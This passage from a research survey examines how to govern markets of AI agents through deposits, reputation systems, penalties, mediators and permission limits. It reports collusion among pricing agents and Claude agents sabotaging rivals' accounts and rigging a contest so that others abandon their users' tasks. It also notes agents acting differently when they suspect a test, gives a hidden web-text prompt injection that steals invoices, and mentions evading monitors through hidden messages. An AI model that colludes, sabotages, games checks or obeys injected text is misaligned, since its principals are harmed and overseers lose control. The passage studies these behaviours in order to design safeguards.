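Tomašev and colleagues would require an agent to post a deposit before accepting high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer judged that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to an insurance pool or to the injured party. Paying the injured party compensates it for the harm but also creates an incentive for false accusations. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes alternatives to a cash deposit. The agent could put up computing credits, or the client's payment could stay in escrow until someone verifies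 the work.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees from clients or steal from them once and start again. In one setting, for every $100 of business, an honest agent earns $6 a period and a dishonest one can take $70 once. Suppose the agent values each period's income at 90 percent of the previous period's, and ignore the cost of good service and anything it could earn after restarting. Its future fees are then worth 6/(1 − 0.9), or $60, so stealing pays more. At 95 percent, they are worth $120, so honesty pays more.

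In the 90 percent case, a deposit of $20 for every $100 of business reduces the gain from stealing to $50. If tying up the deposit costs the agent 3 percent of it each period, the agent's honest income falls to $5.40 a period, worth $54 in total, so honesty pays slightly more. A deposit of $10 would not be enough, since stealing would bring $60 and honesty $57. The deposit has to grow with the agent's business, or the agent could accept ten jobs against a deposit large enough for one.

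Deposits also burden honest agents, who bear the cost of tying up the money every period, whereas a thief loses the deposit only once. In this example, if that cost exceeds 10 percent a period, each extra dollar of deposit takes more from honest agents than from thieves. Gatta and colleagues nevertheless prove, for a simplified version of their model, that raising the deposit never makes stealing more profitable than honesty if honesty paid more before. The proof assumes that the cost of the deposit is always less than the agent's fee. The overseer can reduce this cost by paying interest on deposits.

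### Access that depends on reputation

An overseer can reserve valuable work for agents with good records. An agent that misbehaves then loses future business, and nobody has to collect a fine. But Gatta and colleagues note that a better reputation also gives an agent more to steal. In the 90 percent case without a deposit, an agent with $1,000 of business can steal $700 or earn fees worth $600, so the advantage of stealing grows from $10 to $100. A marketplace that gives its best-rated agents ever larger jobs may increase their incentive to cheat.

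The effective penalty also shrinks if agents can easily replace their identities. A seller that can start again under a new name for 100 will do so rather than pay a fine of 1,000. It can then lose at most 100, so no rate of detection will deter a violation that gains it 200. Reid and colleagues recommend binding every agent to a human principal in a way other agents can check, so that the penalty still applies when the principal uses a new agent.

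The same measure helps against Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many identities. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers many others, which vouch for one another until they look like a large group of satisfied customers. The reputation system counts the endorsements but doesn't detect that they all come from one source.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs of such manipulation in ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on public blockchains. By May 2026, more than 170,000 agents were registered under the standard on the three blockchains they studied. An agent's owner or operator cannot rate it from their own account, but anyone else can rate it without proving they have used its services. On each blockchain, at least 98 percent of ratings included no record of a payment or task.

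Rating an agent costs only a small network fee. On the cheapest blockchain, a single rating costing $0.0027 was typically enough to push an agent's score above 90 out of 100. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much. The system averages the ratings and sets almost no limit on their size, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce the score of an agent with 1,552 ratings from 99.9 to zero.

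Xiong and colleagues flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as likely Sybils because their accounts received their first funds from a common source. A common source does not prove that one party controls the accounts, so the true share may be lower. The researchers recommend using a median instead of an average, limiting each reviewer's influence and giving more weight to reviewers with evidence of a real transaction.

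Other designs make fake praise expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by tracing payments back to sellers the buyer already trusts. In simulations, manipulating the ratings cost an attacker about 20 percent of what the targeted buyers spent in total. Fake reviews can also expose clients to unlimited losses if an agent's payment limit rises with its reputation. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a cap on those losses that fake identities cannot raise by dealing only with one another. Both approaches probably make it harder for an honest newcomer to find its first customers.

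### When careful agents cost more

Safety checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents that run them may lose business to agents that don't. Rauba and colleagues describe the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a good car refuse to pay extra for one, so sellers of good cars leave. Fines don't solve this problem if the harm is rare or hard to trace, because careless agents then seldom pay them.

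Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. But buyers must be able to trust the certificates, and the issuer must estimate risks that may be unclear until an agent attempts a complex task. An overseer could also ask certified agents for smaller deposits, which would offset part of the cost of the checks. Smaller deposits would make a false certificate more valuable, however, so the issuer would need to retest agents periodically.

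### Borrowing from cartel law

Idowu and colleagues sort the tools that authorities use against human cartels into five groups and propose a counterpart to each for AI agents. In the deterrence condition, monitoring and rewards for confession raise p, sanctions raise S, and market design lowers the gain from colluding. Governance supports the other four by keeping the overseer competent and independent.

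| Tool against human cartels | Counterpart for AI agents | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, such as fines and bans | Penalties in training, loss of tools, suspension | It is hard to trace collusion to one agent or training step; a slightly altered copy may escape the penalty |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report; bounties for agents that detect collusion | Agents may file false reports, or collude without any awareness of it |
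| Monitoring and auditing | Logs of messages and actions, overseer agents, random audits | Similar models may act alike without coordinating; agents may learn to evade detection |
| Market design, such as sealed bids | Delayed or partial information about rivals, a mix of different models | Limits on communication also hinder useful cooperation; agents may signal through timing |
| Governance, such as outside oversight and staff rotation | Separate teams for building and monitoring agents, staged launches, human power to shut agents down | People cannot review millions of interactions a day; responsibility is often unclear |

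Leniency programmes set cartel members against one another by offering immunity to the first that confesses. In a European case against truck makers, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the others paid €2.93 billion between them. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's proposed version for pricing agents. The first seller to cut its price is guaranteed extra revenue, but only if its rivals then cut theirs to punish it. The threat of retaliation no longer protects the cartel, so in theory every seller rushes to cut first and the overseer never has to pay. In practice, agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward, so it must be large enough to break up collusion but not so large that reporting becomes their most profitable strategy.

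All the tools that depend on detection also require the overseer to know what honest competition looks like, and a new market may have no record of it. Sellers that use the same model may raise prices together because they respond in the same way to a rise in costs. Fining them would punish legitimate behaviour, but ignoring every such pattern would mean missing real collusion.

Market design has an advantage where new identities are easy to create or principals cannot pay, because it does not depend on finding or fining anyone. The European Commission used it with container shipping companies that had been publicly announcing future price rises. It had them stop publishing non-binding price intentions, without fining them, which made it harder for each company to predict what the others would charge.

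Idowu and colleagues did not test their full set of proposals, and they warn that some may work against each other. For instance, an overseer that restricts messages between agents to prevent collusion may also make it harder for an agent to report collusion.

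## What experiments show about rules and penalties for AI agents

The tools in the last table come from experience with people. To find out which of them work on AI agents, researchers have tested agents in simulated markets, banks and towns under different rules. The most direct test of fines is the "Institutional AI" trial, and some of the calculations above use its penalty rates.

### A market with two firms and two products

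In each run of the trial, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had two language-model agents manage competing firms that made the same two products. The setting came from an earlier study by Lin and co-authors. One product cost a firm $40 a unit to make and the other cost $50, and its rival's costs were the reverse. Every round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as their combined output rose. The agents could not message each other, but they saw up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and they kept notes for later rounds. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit.

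Firms like these can collude if each makes only the product that costs it less to produce and leaves the other to its rival, which gives each firm a near-monopoly. Lin and co-authors had seen older OpenAI models quickly settle into this pattern.

The trial used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six configurations. Each configuration had 15 runs under each of three sets of rules, for 90 runs per set:

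- **No rules.** The agents received only their instructions and the market information.
- **Written prohibition.** A notice in each prompt banned coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production. It warned of possible monitoring but threatened no specific penalty.
- **Published rules with penalties.** Software checked the market every round and could warn, fine or suspend a firm. Each firm also received a notice every round with its status, its rival's status and advice on regaining good standing.

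The main outcome was a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how far firms specialise in one product and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with what game theory predicts for competing firms.

| Average result | No rules | Written prohibition | Published rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
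| Specialisation above the competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The penalties lowered the average tier in all six configurations. The prohibition had no consistent effect. Under it, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

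This seems to conflict with the purchasing test by Okamoto, Erol and Erol, in which Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a rule that was merely stated in the prompt. The kind of rule may explain the difference. An agent can check a single purchase against a list of certified suppliers, but a violation is harder to recognize when two firms divide a market through many small changes, each of which looks like ordinary profit-seeking.

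### Whether the firms stopped colluding

The software that opened cases against firms and the collusion tier both relied partly on specialisation and concentration. The notices advised firms to diversify across products. A firm that followed this advice could therefore pass the software's checks and improve its score without lowering prices.

For example, suppose the price of each product is $100 minus half the combined output, as in the market that Lin and co-authors used. The table compares three ways the two firms could behave.

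| Behaviour | Each firm's output (cheaper product, dearer product) | Price of each product | Profit per firm | Collusion tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 46.7 and 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| Divide the market | 60 and 0 | $70 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Make both products but hold back output | 36 and 24 | $70 | $1,560 | 0 |

Shoppers pay $70 in the last two cases, but the tier depends only on how firms divide the market. Firms that diversify and hold back output still earn $116 more per round than they would by competing.

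Nothing in the results shows that the agents did this, and the software also checked for firms whose outputs stayed too similar. The fall in profits is some evidence of a real change. Average profit fell by 16 percent, while severe collusion dropped from half of all runs to one in eighteen. The fall in profit is not small, since in the example a complete change from dividing the market to competing would cut profit by only 20 percent.

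However, the fines also reduced profits. The software imposed 427 fines, and a sample notice records one of $1,442. Some of the fall in profits is therefore money the regulator took, so the profit figures may overstate how much shoppers gained. Prices and total output would be better measures because they don't depend on which firm makes which product. An overseer who adopts a scheme like this should judge it by a measure that the detector doesn't use and the notices don't mention.

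### Whether fines or notices did the work

The penalties came with much more information than the written prohibition did. The prohibition was the same in every round, while the notices stated whether a firm was under review, what it had paid and what to do next. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties themselves and how much came from the added information.

The software issued 303 warnings and 12 suspensions as well as the fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one such action. Most runs therefore included both advice and sanctions. The main comparison has no condition with notices alone, although Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how prominently the notices mentioned fines while choosing their settings. It would help to add one condition that sends the same notices but deducts nothing, and another that deducts fines without explaining them.

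An overseer who can't collect fines, perhaps because the agents' principals have no money, needs to know whether the feedback or the fines caused most of the effect. Notices alone could still work if it was the feedback, but if it was the fines, agents might learn to ignore notices that carry no fine. The trial also put each notice directly into the agent's prompt. A marketplace can't do that with another firm's agent unless it makes this a condition of entry and can check that the firm complies.

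### Mediators and contracts

Other rules are meant to make a breach pointless or impossible instead of punishing it. CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compared four such rules: playing the same partner repeatedly, seeing a new partner's past behaviour, delegating to a mediator and signing contracts. Six models played four games in every possible pairing.

In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, but defect for a player who delegates alone. When the other player delegates, delegating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. When the other player defects, both choices yield 1, so an agent loses nothing by delegating. A contract can have the same effect by moving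 money. If a defector must pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3.

Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation, while repeating the game worked much less well when agents faced varied partners. Cooperation rose further when Tewolde and colleagues simulated models becoming more common as they earned more. In the savings game that Huynh and colleagues studied, which had no contracts or mediation, a similar process favoured the model that paid least. Competition among models can therefore strengthen the effect of a good rule or worsen the effects of not having one.

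Contracts worked much less well in a larger market. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated 18 traders, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each made one of three goods, losing 1 for each unit it made and gaining 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two. The traders bartered, and any of them could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Four programs that always cheated joined in round 51, four more in round 101 and another eight in round 151. The table shows how much the average honest trader gained under each rule.

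| Rule added to ordinary messages | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

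When both sides of a trade used the mediator, software carried out the exchange and neither side could cheat. The mediator was free, and traders used it for 58 percent of trades. Contracts took several steps to propose, review and sign, and many traders avoided them. Traders completed 2,717 trades in the market with contracts, compared with 12,563 in the market with messages alone. They also broke 21 percent of the contracts that fell due, despite a penalty worth twice the value of a traded unit.

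Ng and Shen then tried to defeat the mediator with cheating language-model agents. The most damaging version mentioned real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It also flooded traders with tempting proposals, and it cut honest traders' gains by 13 percent. The mediator could guarantee a trade only once two agents had agreed to it, so it couldn't stop lies from discouraging them from agreeing.

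Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps are hard to interpret. The simplest attack raised honest traders' gains by 14 percent. Ng and Shen think the attackers served as extra trading partners, but chance could also produce a difference of that size. The mediator's 29 percent lead over messages alone is more convincing than the 7 percent deficit for contracts.

Mediation also helped most in a benchmark of more varied situations. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models chose the action best for both sides combined 61 percent of the time. The researchers then gave six models a description of one of five arrangements: messages, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments or a mediator. All five raised the share of such choices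 on average, the mediator by 31 percentage points and binding contracts by only 3.

Contracts made outcomes worse in some scenarios. In the game of Chicken, two players are like drivers heading towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is that neither does. Without any arrangement, both models went straight in 6 percent of cases. This rose to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight. An overseer who uses commitments in such a situation needs to make sure that they settle what both sides will do.

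Mediation worked well in all three studies, but the mediator had a different role in each. In CoopEval it acts for the players, and in the marketplace it carries out the exchange. In Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, it only recommends an action to each side. A recommendation does not change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that only maximised its payoff would ignore it, and any improvement depends on the agents' willingness to follow it. The evidence is therefore stronger for mediators that control the transaction than for those that give advice.

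The meaning of "contract" varies just as much, from a transfer of money to a penalty for non-delivery or a fixed choice of action. This may partly explain why contracts do so well in one study and so poorly in the others. The number of steps also matters, because a contract that settles a single game takes much less effort than one that traders must negotiate for every exchange.

### Why punishment often failed

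The court and the option to pay for punishment gave the worst results in the marketplace. The court charged 1 to file a complaint and made a guilty trader pay 5. Under the punishment option, a trader could spend 1 to take 3 from someone else. Ng and Shen suggest that the fees discouraged complaints and that traders left others to pay for punishment.

That explanation is incomplete. Traders with these options gained 35 to 41 percent less than those with messages alone in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived. If they had ignored the options, they should have done about as well. Perhaps they punished one another, which destroyed 4 units of value for each unit spent, or perhaps the threat of punishment discouraged trade. A court may therefore do harm even if no one uses it.

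There is other evidence that agents are reluctant to pay for enforcement. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors and cited by Ng and Shen, had models contribute to a shared fund and let them pay to punish those who held back. Conventional language models contributed 69 to 94 percent of what they could, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed only 27 to 63 percent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues add that reasoning models often stayed out of the group that could punish, while some of the others joined it and cooperated. These models are now old, but the result suggests that an overseer should fund and run enforcement itself instead of relying on agents to volunteer. The marketplace's automatic regulator, which required no action from traders, beat messages alone by 7 percent and spread the gains most evenly.

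Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared prevention with punishment in a simulated town of ten agents, all running a Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but they could also steal, intimidate, punch and burn buildings. When software blocked these four actions, no crimes took place in any of eight runs, although the agents attempted 124. Crimes were more common when the town punished them afterwards than when there was no enforcement. In five runs of each setup, the researchers counted 191 crimes without enforcement, 267 when proof depended on witnesses and 260 when it came from a signed record of every action.

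Few victims had reported the crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to do so. A further experiment let agents file reports from anywhere. The signed record then proved 92 percent of reports, compared with 42 percent for witnesses, and there were 118 crimes instead of 154. But one agent, Anchor, committed 86 percent of the crimes. Its prompt told it to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. After a sanction, an agent typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. Criminals also attacked those who had reported them.

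The sanctions were too weak to deter even an agent trying to maximize its score. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an offender gained 80 points from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. Victims or witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was only about 69 points, even if the record proved every report. At that reporting rate, the sanction would have had to exceed 240 points to outweigh the gain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how agents would respond to an adequate penalty.

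These details help explain why fines appeared to work in the two-firm market but not in the town. The firms were told to maximise profit, the software did not need anyone to report a breach, and the top fine took a whole round's profit. In the town, Anchor's instructions rewarded the behaviour the sanctions were meant to stop. The other nine agents did commit fewer crimes when proof was certain (11 compared with 28), but their prompts also told them that a reported crime would always be proven, so the proof and the announcement may each have contributed.

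Prevention also had limits. In one run the software allowed a small number of intimidations, and once the agents used them up, they switched to punching. A block has to cover the substitutes for a harmful action as well as the action itself. The researchers removed only 4 of 39 tools and chose them because they were crimes, so the experiment doesn't show what honest agents lose when a blocked action resembles a useful one.

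### What happened without an honest referee

Most of these experiments depend on an enforcer that can't cheat, because the simulation itself applies the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues dropped that assumption in a final set of 20 runs. They divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation, which included Anchor, run the software that refused crimes and judged complaints.

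While the host was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports against agents from the other organisations. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints and all 55 of its own false ones. The other organisations' agents filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, even though none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents from the town.

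In the alternative design, each organisation checked every action against a shared record, and an action went ahead only if the other two accepted it. The same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions. This supports dividing the referee's powers among parties that don't trust one another, but the test was narrow. Only one organisation cheated, it followed a script, and it applied the rules honestly to the others' actions. The researchers didn't test a rival that blocked legitimate actions or two organisations that lied together, either of which might have caused problems. The agents also couldn't attack the software. All three researchers helped to design the type system that checks the entries, and two designed the underlying protocol. They registered their plans in advance and published every run.

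A mediator raises the same difficulty. It controls the exchange, so it can protect both sides of a trade, but it can also favour one side. The marketplace simulation couldn't measure that risk because its mediator always followed the rules.

### Commitments that prevent a panic

Agents can cause a collective failure without cheating or breaking a rule. In a bank run, each depositor withdraws money fearing that others will, and the withdrawals can bring down a sound bank. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated this with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. It also simulated lenders deciding whether to renew a borrower's loans, and backers deciding whether to fund a project that needed a minimum sum.

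The experiments tested seven models in each setting, with five episodes per model and rule. Under one rule, the bank, borrower or project founder offered to pay agents who committed their money. Under another, that party asked for commitments without offering payment. Under a third, the participants formed their own coalitions. The table shows how often episodes ended well in each setting.

| Rule | Bank survived | Borrower repaid everyone | Project launched |
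|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid agreements | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Participants' coalitions | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Paying for commitments helped, but it saved fewer banks and borrowers than unpaid agreements did. Banks and borrowers offered payments sparingly because the payments added to what they owed. Paying led to the most project launches, however. Everyone got their money back if a project failed to launch, so waiting was less damaging than in a bank run.

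Timing also seems to matter. Agents succeeded in 82 percent of episodes when they committed more than 45 percent of the money within three rounds, compared with 37 percent when they committed 10 percent or less. Early commitments may have reassured the other agents, as Fu and colleagues suggest. But agents that were already confident may have been more willing both to commit early and to stay, so the comparison doesn't prove that committing early caused the success.

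The results behind these averages differed sharply between models. With coalitions, the bank survived in all 25 episodes run with five of the models, but in only 1 of the 10 run with the two GPT models. An overseer who had tested only one group would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Software also enforced the commitments by preventing an agent from withdrawing the money it had committed, either for a fixed period or until it had given notice. These results therefore support contracts with software enforcement, which the marketplace's mediator also had. They don't show that a voluntary pledge would calm a panic.

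### Rules of exchange and rules made by agents

An overseer can also change results without penalties, by choosing how agents trade. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers and four sellers the same values and costs under five sets of trading rules. When a central system collected sealed bids and matched them, the agents achieved 88.6 percent of the possible gains from trade. When it paired buyers and sellers at random and each made one proposal, they achieved 56.4 percent.

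The best rule again depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains with central matching but only 35 percent in a continuous auction, where traders arrived in turn and could accept or post an offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the auction, achieving 81 percent of the possible gains there and 64 percent with central matching. Agents have less to do under central matching because they only state a price and the system finds the trades. This may make it a safer choice when the overseer doesn't know which models will take part.

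Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had conflicting tasks and no rules for resolving the conflict. Three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon began to sabotage one another. They disabled accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work and disguised their code as a rival's.

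Of the 120 episodes run with Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. Of the 120 run with each of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended with one agent locking out the others or didn't end at all. This is evidence that better agents can resolve some conflicts without an overseer. But in some episodes the Mythos agents locked out their rivals before making peace. Limiting each agent's power over the others' accounts would have removed one of the main ways they attacked each other, whichever model was in use.

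In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents created their own rule by holding a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The contest ended the fighting, but it led the two losing agents to abandon what their users had asked for. Anthropic gave the three agents conflicting instructions, and in a real organisation the people who issued them would be better placed to decide which should prevail. An overseer could require agents to stop and ask those people when they find that their tasks conflict.

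### What simulated trials leave untested

No principal responded to a penalty in any of these trials. A real firm might rewrite its agent's instructions, contest the fine, hide its revenue or take its business elsewhere. Some of these responses would make penalties more effective and others less so. Agents may also act differently if they suspect they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and found such signs in an average of 0.34 percent of samples. This method can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

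Short runs leave little time for penalties to work or for agents to find ways around them. The town ran for only two or three simulated days. In the experiment where agents could report from anywhere, the punished agent committed no further crime after 8 of the 57 sanctions, but 7 of those 8 came in the last two hours. The 200-round marketplace lasted longer, but Ng and Shen tested each rule in only one run. No trial was long enough to show whether a firm would treat fines as a routine cost or whether an expelled agent would return under a new name.

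The populations were also small, from two firms to a few dozen traders. Detecting collusion between two firms is simpler than finding a group of colluders among hundreds. Collusion also occurs with more than two sellers. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of three to eight pricing agents colluded even after the researchers removed every direct channel between them.

Many of the trials used only copies of one model, which tend to make the same choices. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. These trials may therefore overstate how reliable a rule would be, or how likely a panic would be, among agents from many developers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found similar effects whether they paired different models or copies of the same one, but each market had only two firms.

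Most of the comparisons test one rule at a time, but a real marketplace would probably combine several. Ng and Shen suggest pairing their mediator, which would secure each trade, with the automatic regulator, which would check for patterns across trades. They haven't yet tested whether the combination works better than either alone, or whether the regulator's penalties would drive away traders whom the mediator already protects.

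## Setting permissions, quotas and automatic stops

Fines work only if an agent or its principal responds to them. Capability limits don't depend on a response, because they prevent the agent from taking the blocked action. In the simulated town, blocking crimes worked where punishing them had failed. But limits can also block useful work, and agents may find a way around them that the designer overlooked. Permissions determine which actions an agent can take, quotas limit how much it can use, and automatic stops interrupt activity when something seems to be going wrong.

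### Giving each agent only what its task needs

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security under which a program has only the permissions its task requires. An agent that books travel needs access to a calendar and a booking service, but not to the payroll. If someone tricks the agent or the model makes a mistake, the damage is limited to what the agent can reach.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role, such as data analyst or code executor, when it enters a market. The market's software would then use the role to decide which services the agent can call and which database tables it can read. Reid and colleagues advise against letting an agent use its principal's login. A borrowed login makes it hard to tell who did what and gives the agent access to everything the principal can reach.

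Permissions should also limit the data an agent receives. In tests by Mireshghallah and co-authors, cited by Reid and colleagues, models summarising meetings with several participants leaked private information about 40 percent of the time, even when the prompt explicitly told them to protect it. An agent can't leak data it never received, so one method gives it placeholders, such as a tag instead of a customer's date of birth. Separate software checks whether the recipient is allowed to have the real date and, if so, fills it in at the end. The agent can complete a form this way, but it can't work out whether the customer is old enough to buy something.

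The permissions a task will need are often hard to predict. If they are set too narrowly, agents keep asking people for more, and Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests make reviewers approve by reflex. If 50 agents each ask for an extra permission every three minutes, they make 1,000 requests an hour. A reviewer who spends one minute on each can handle 60 an hour, so the firm would need 17 reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's load and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed the cap. They would also let software decide on actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse.

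### Keeping dangerous capabilities apart

Some permissions are fairly safe alone but dangerous together. The best-known combination is the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. Suppose an assistant reads its owner's email, browses the web and sends messages. It visits a web page with hidden text that tells AI agents to forward recent invoices to a certain address. If the assistant follows the instruction, it can find the invoices and send them. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft, because the assistant would have no invoices to steal, would never see the hidden text or would have no way to send the invoices out.

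*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing these capabilities among several agents. One agent summarises the private mail under strict rules. Another reads web pages in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm. A third sends messages but receives only approved content. A verifier checks everything that passes between the agents, so the planted text has to get past it. An overseer can also log, filter, slow or block messages between agents.

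Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar separation for whole markets. An agent in a part of the market that runs code could not directly call an agent that holds data. It would have to go through a slower gateway that the overseer monitors.

Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* applies the idea to the boundary between agents and the human economy, describing six "gates" that control access to legal standing, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as computing power, and paid work. The risk of opening one gate depends on which others are open. For example, access to payments is much riskier if an agent can also earn money and buy computing power. Because different organisations control the gates, a bank that opens accounts for agents and a cloud company that accepts them as customers may each make a reasonable decision, yet together they could allow an agent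 to pay for copies of itself.

### The case for bounded agents

Hyland and colleagues turn this kind of separation into a general approach to AI safety. They call an agent bounded if its information, computing power, authority or tools are limited. They argue that a system of bounded agents can still be highly capable, much as a firm can do things that none of its employees could do alone. For example, a general model might work out a procedure for a narrower agent to repeat. The general model doesn't need to keep the authority to act while the narrower agent works.

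An overseer can also test a narrow agent against a contract much more easily than it can test everything a general model might do. The contract might specify what kind of output each kind of input must produce, for example that a bug report must lead to a code change that passes certain tests. Permissions still matter as much as skill. Hyland and colleagues note that a powerful planner may be acceptable if it can't execute its plans, while a weak agent with excessive permissions may be dangerous.

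The central difficulty is that a system can be unsafe even if every agent meets its contract. If P₁ to Pₙ are the agents' contracts and G is the safety property required of the whole system, P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ does not in general imply G.

Suppose the web agent must report accurately what a page contains, the mail agent must answer questions from colleagues, and the sending agent must write only to approved firms. A hotel on the approved list says on its web page that guests must include their latest invoice with a booking. The web agent reports this, the mail agent finds the invoice, and the sending agent sends it to the hotel. Every agent has met its contract, but private data has still left the firm. The contracts lacked a rule covering the whole path, such as a ban on sending out anything from the mail in response to instructions on a web page.

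A system can enforce a rule like that by tracking where information came from. Tomašev and colleagues cite CaMeL, a design in which a separate program controls where data can flow. Even if the model follows a planted instruction, the program blocks any flow that the security rules forbid.

Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a system into bounded agents is only a rule of thumb until researchers can prove when local guarantees hold for the whole system. Agents may hide forbidden information in permitted messages, or recombine the capabilities that the designer separated by delegating tasks to one another. The approach is therefore most convincing when the designer can name the dangerous combination of capabilities in advance, as with the lethal trifecta.

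### Authority that can only shrink

When one agent delegates to another, it should pass on only the permissions the subtask needs, and never more than it holds itself. For example, a travel agent that can read a calendar and spend $2,000 might let a hotel-search agent see three dates on the calendar but not spend any money.

An agent can get around such limits by asking a less restricted agent to act for it. Security engineers call the agent that complies a "confused deputy". Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. They recommend checking authority at every sensitive action, rather than once at the start of a task, and never treating another agent's request as proof of permission.

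A rule that agents can't delegate more authority than they hold isn't enough to control spending. An agent with a $1,000 limit could follow the rule and still give five others a limit of $1,000 each, allowing them to spend $5,000 together. The agent has to divide its budget among the five, or their spending has to count toward one shared limit.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* addresses a related problem, in which a trusted agent passes work to one that could not have obtained it directly. Agents earn a tier through tests of how reliably they behave under pressure, and each tier has a budget ceiling. A chain of agents can accept only work that its lowest-tier member could accept, and an agent that delegates remains liable for what the other agent does. Test scores count for less as they age. If an agent scores 0.9, needs 0.8 to keep its tier and loses 1 percent of its score a day,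 it must retake the tests after about 12 days.

The proposal includes a proof that an agent's exposure never exceeds its tier's ceiling. But exposure here means the total penalties in the agent's current contracts, and an agent with a $100 contract could do far more than $100 of damage. The rule also can't limit delegation that the system doesn't detect.

Authority can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, its principal realised the limit should have been $10,000 and lowered it. The agent had checked its authority only at the start, so it agreed to a deal above the new limit. A second check just before committing would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would at least have let the principal cancel.

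Stopping an agent raises a similar problem, because agents it started may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown order pass automatically to every agent further down the chain. As a backup, each agent can have a fixed lifespan, and the platform can cap how many run at once.

### Testing guards against relabelled files

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested how well different rules keep a restriction in force as work moves between organisations. A planning agent held a confidential file belonging to one organisation, Alpha, and needed a specialist to work on it. It could use Alpha's own specialist or one at another organisation, Beta, whose work was often worth more. The agent was allowed to send the file to Beta only with approval or, in some cases, after an authorised process had removed the sensitive content.

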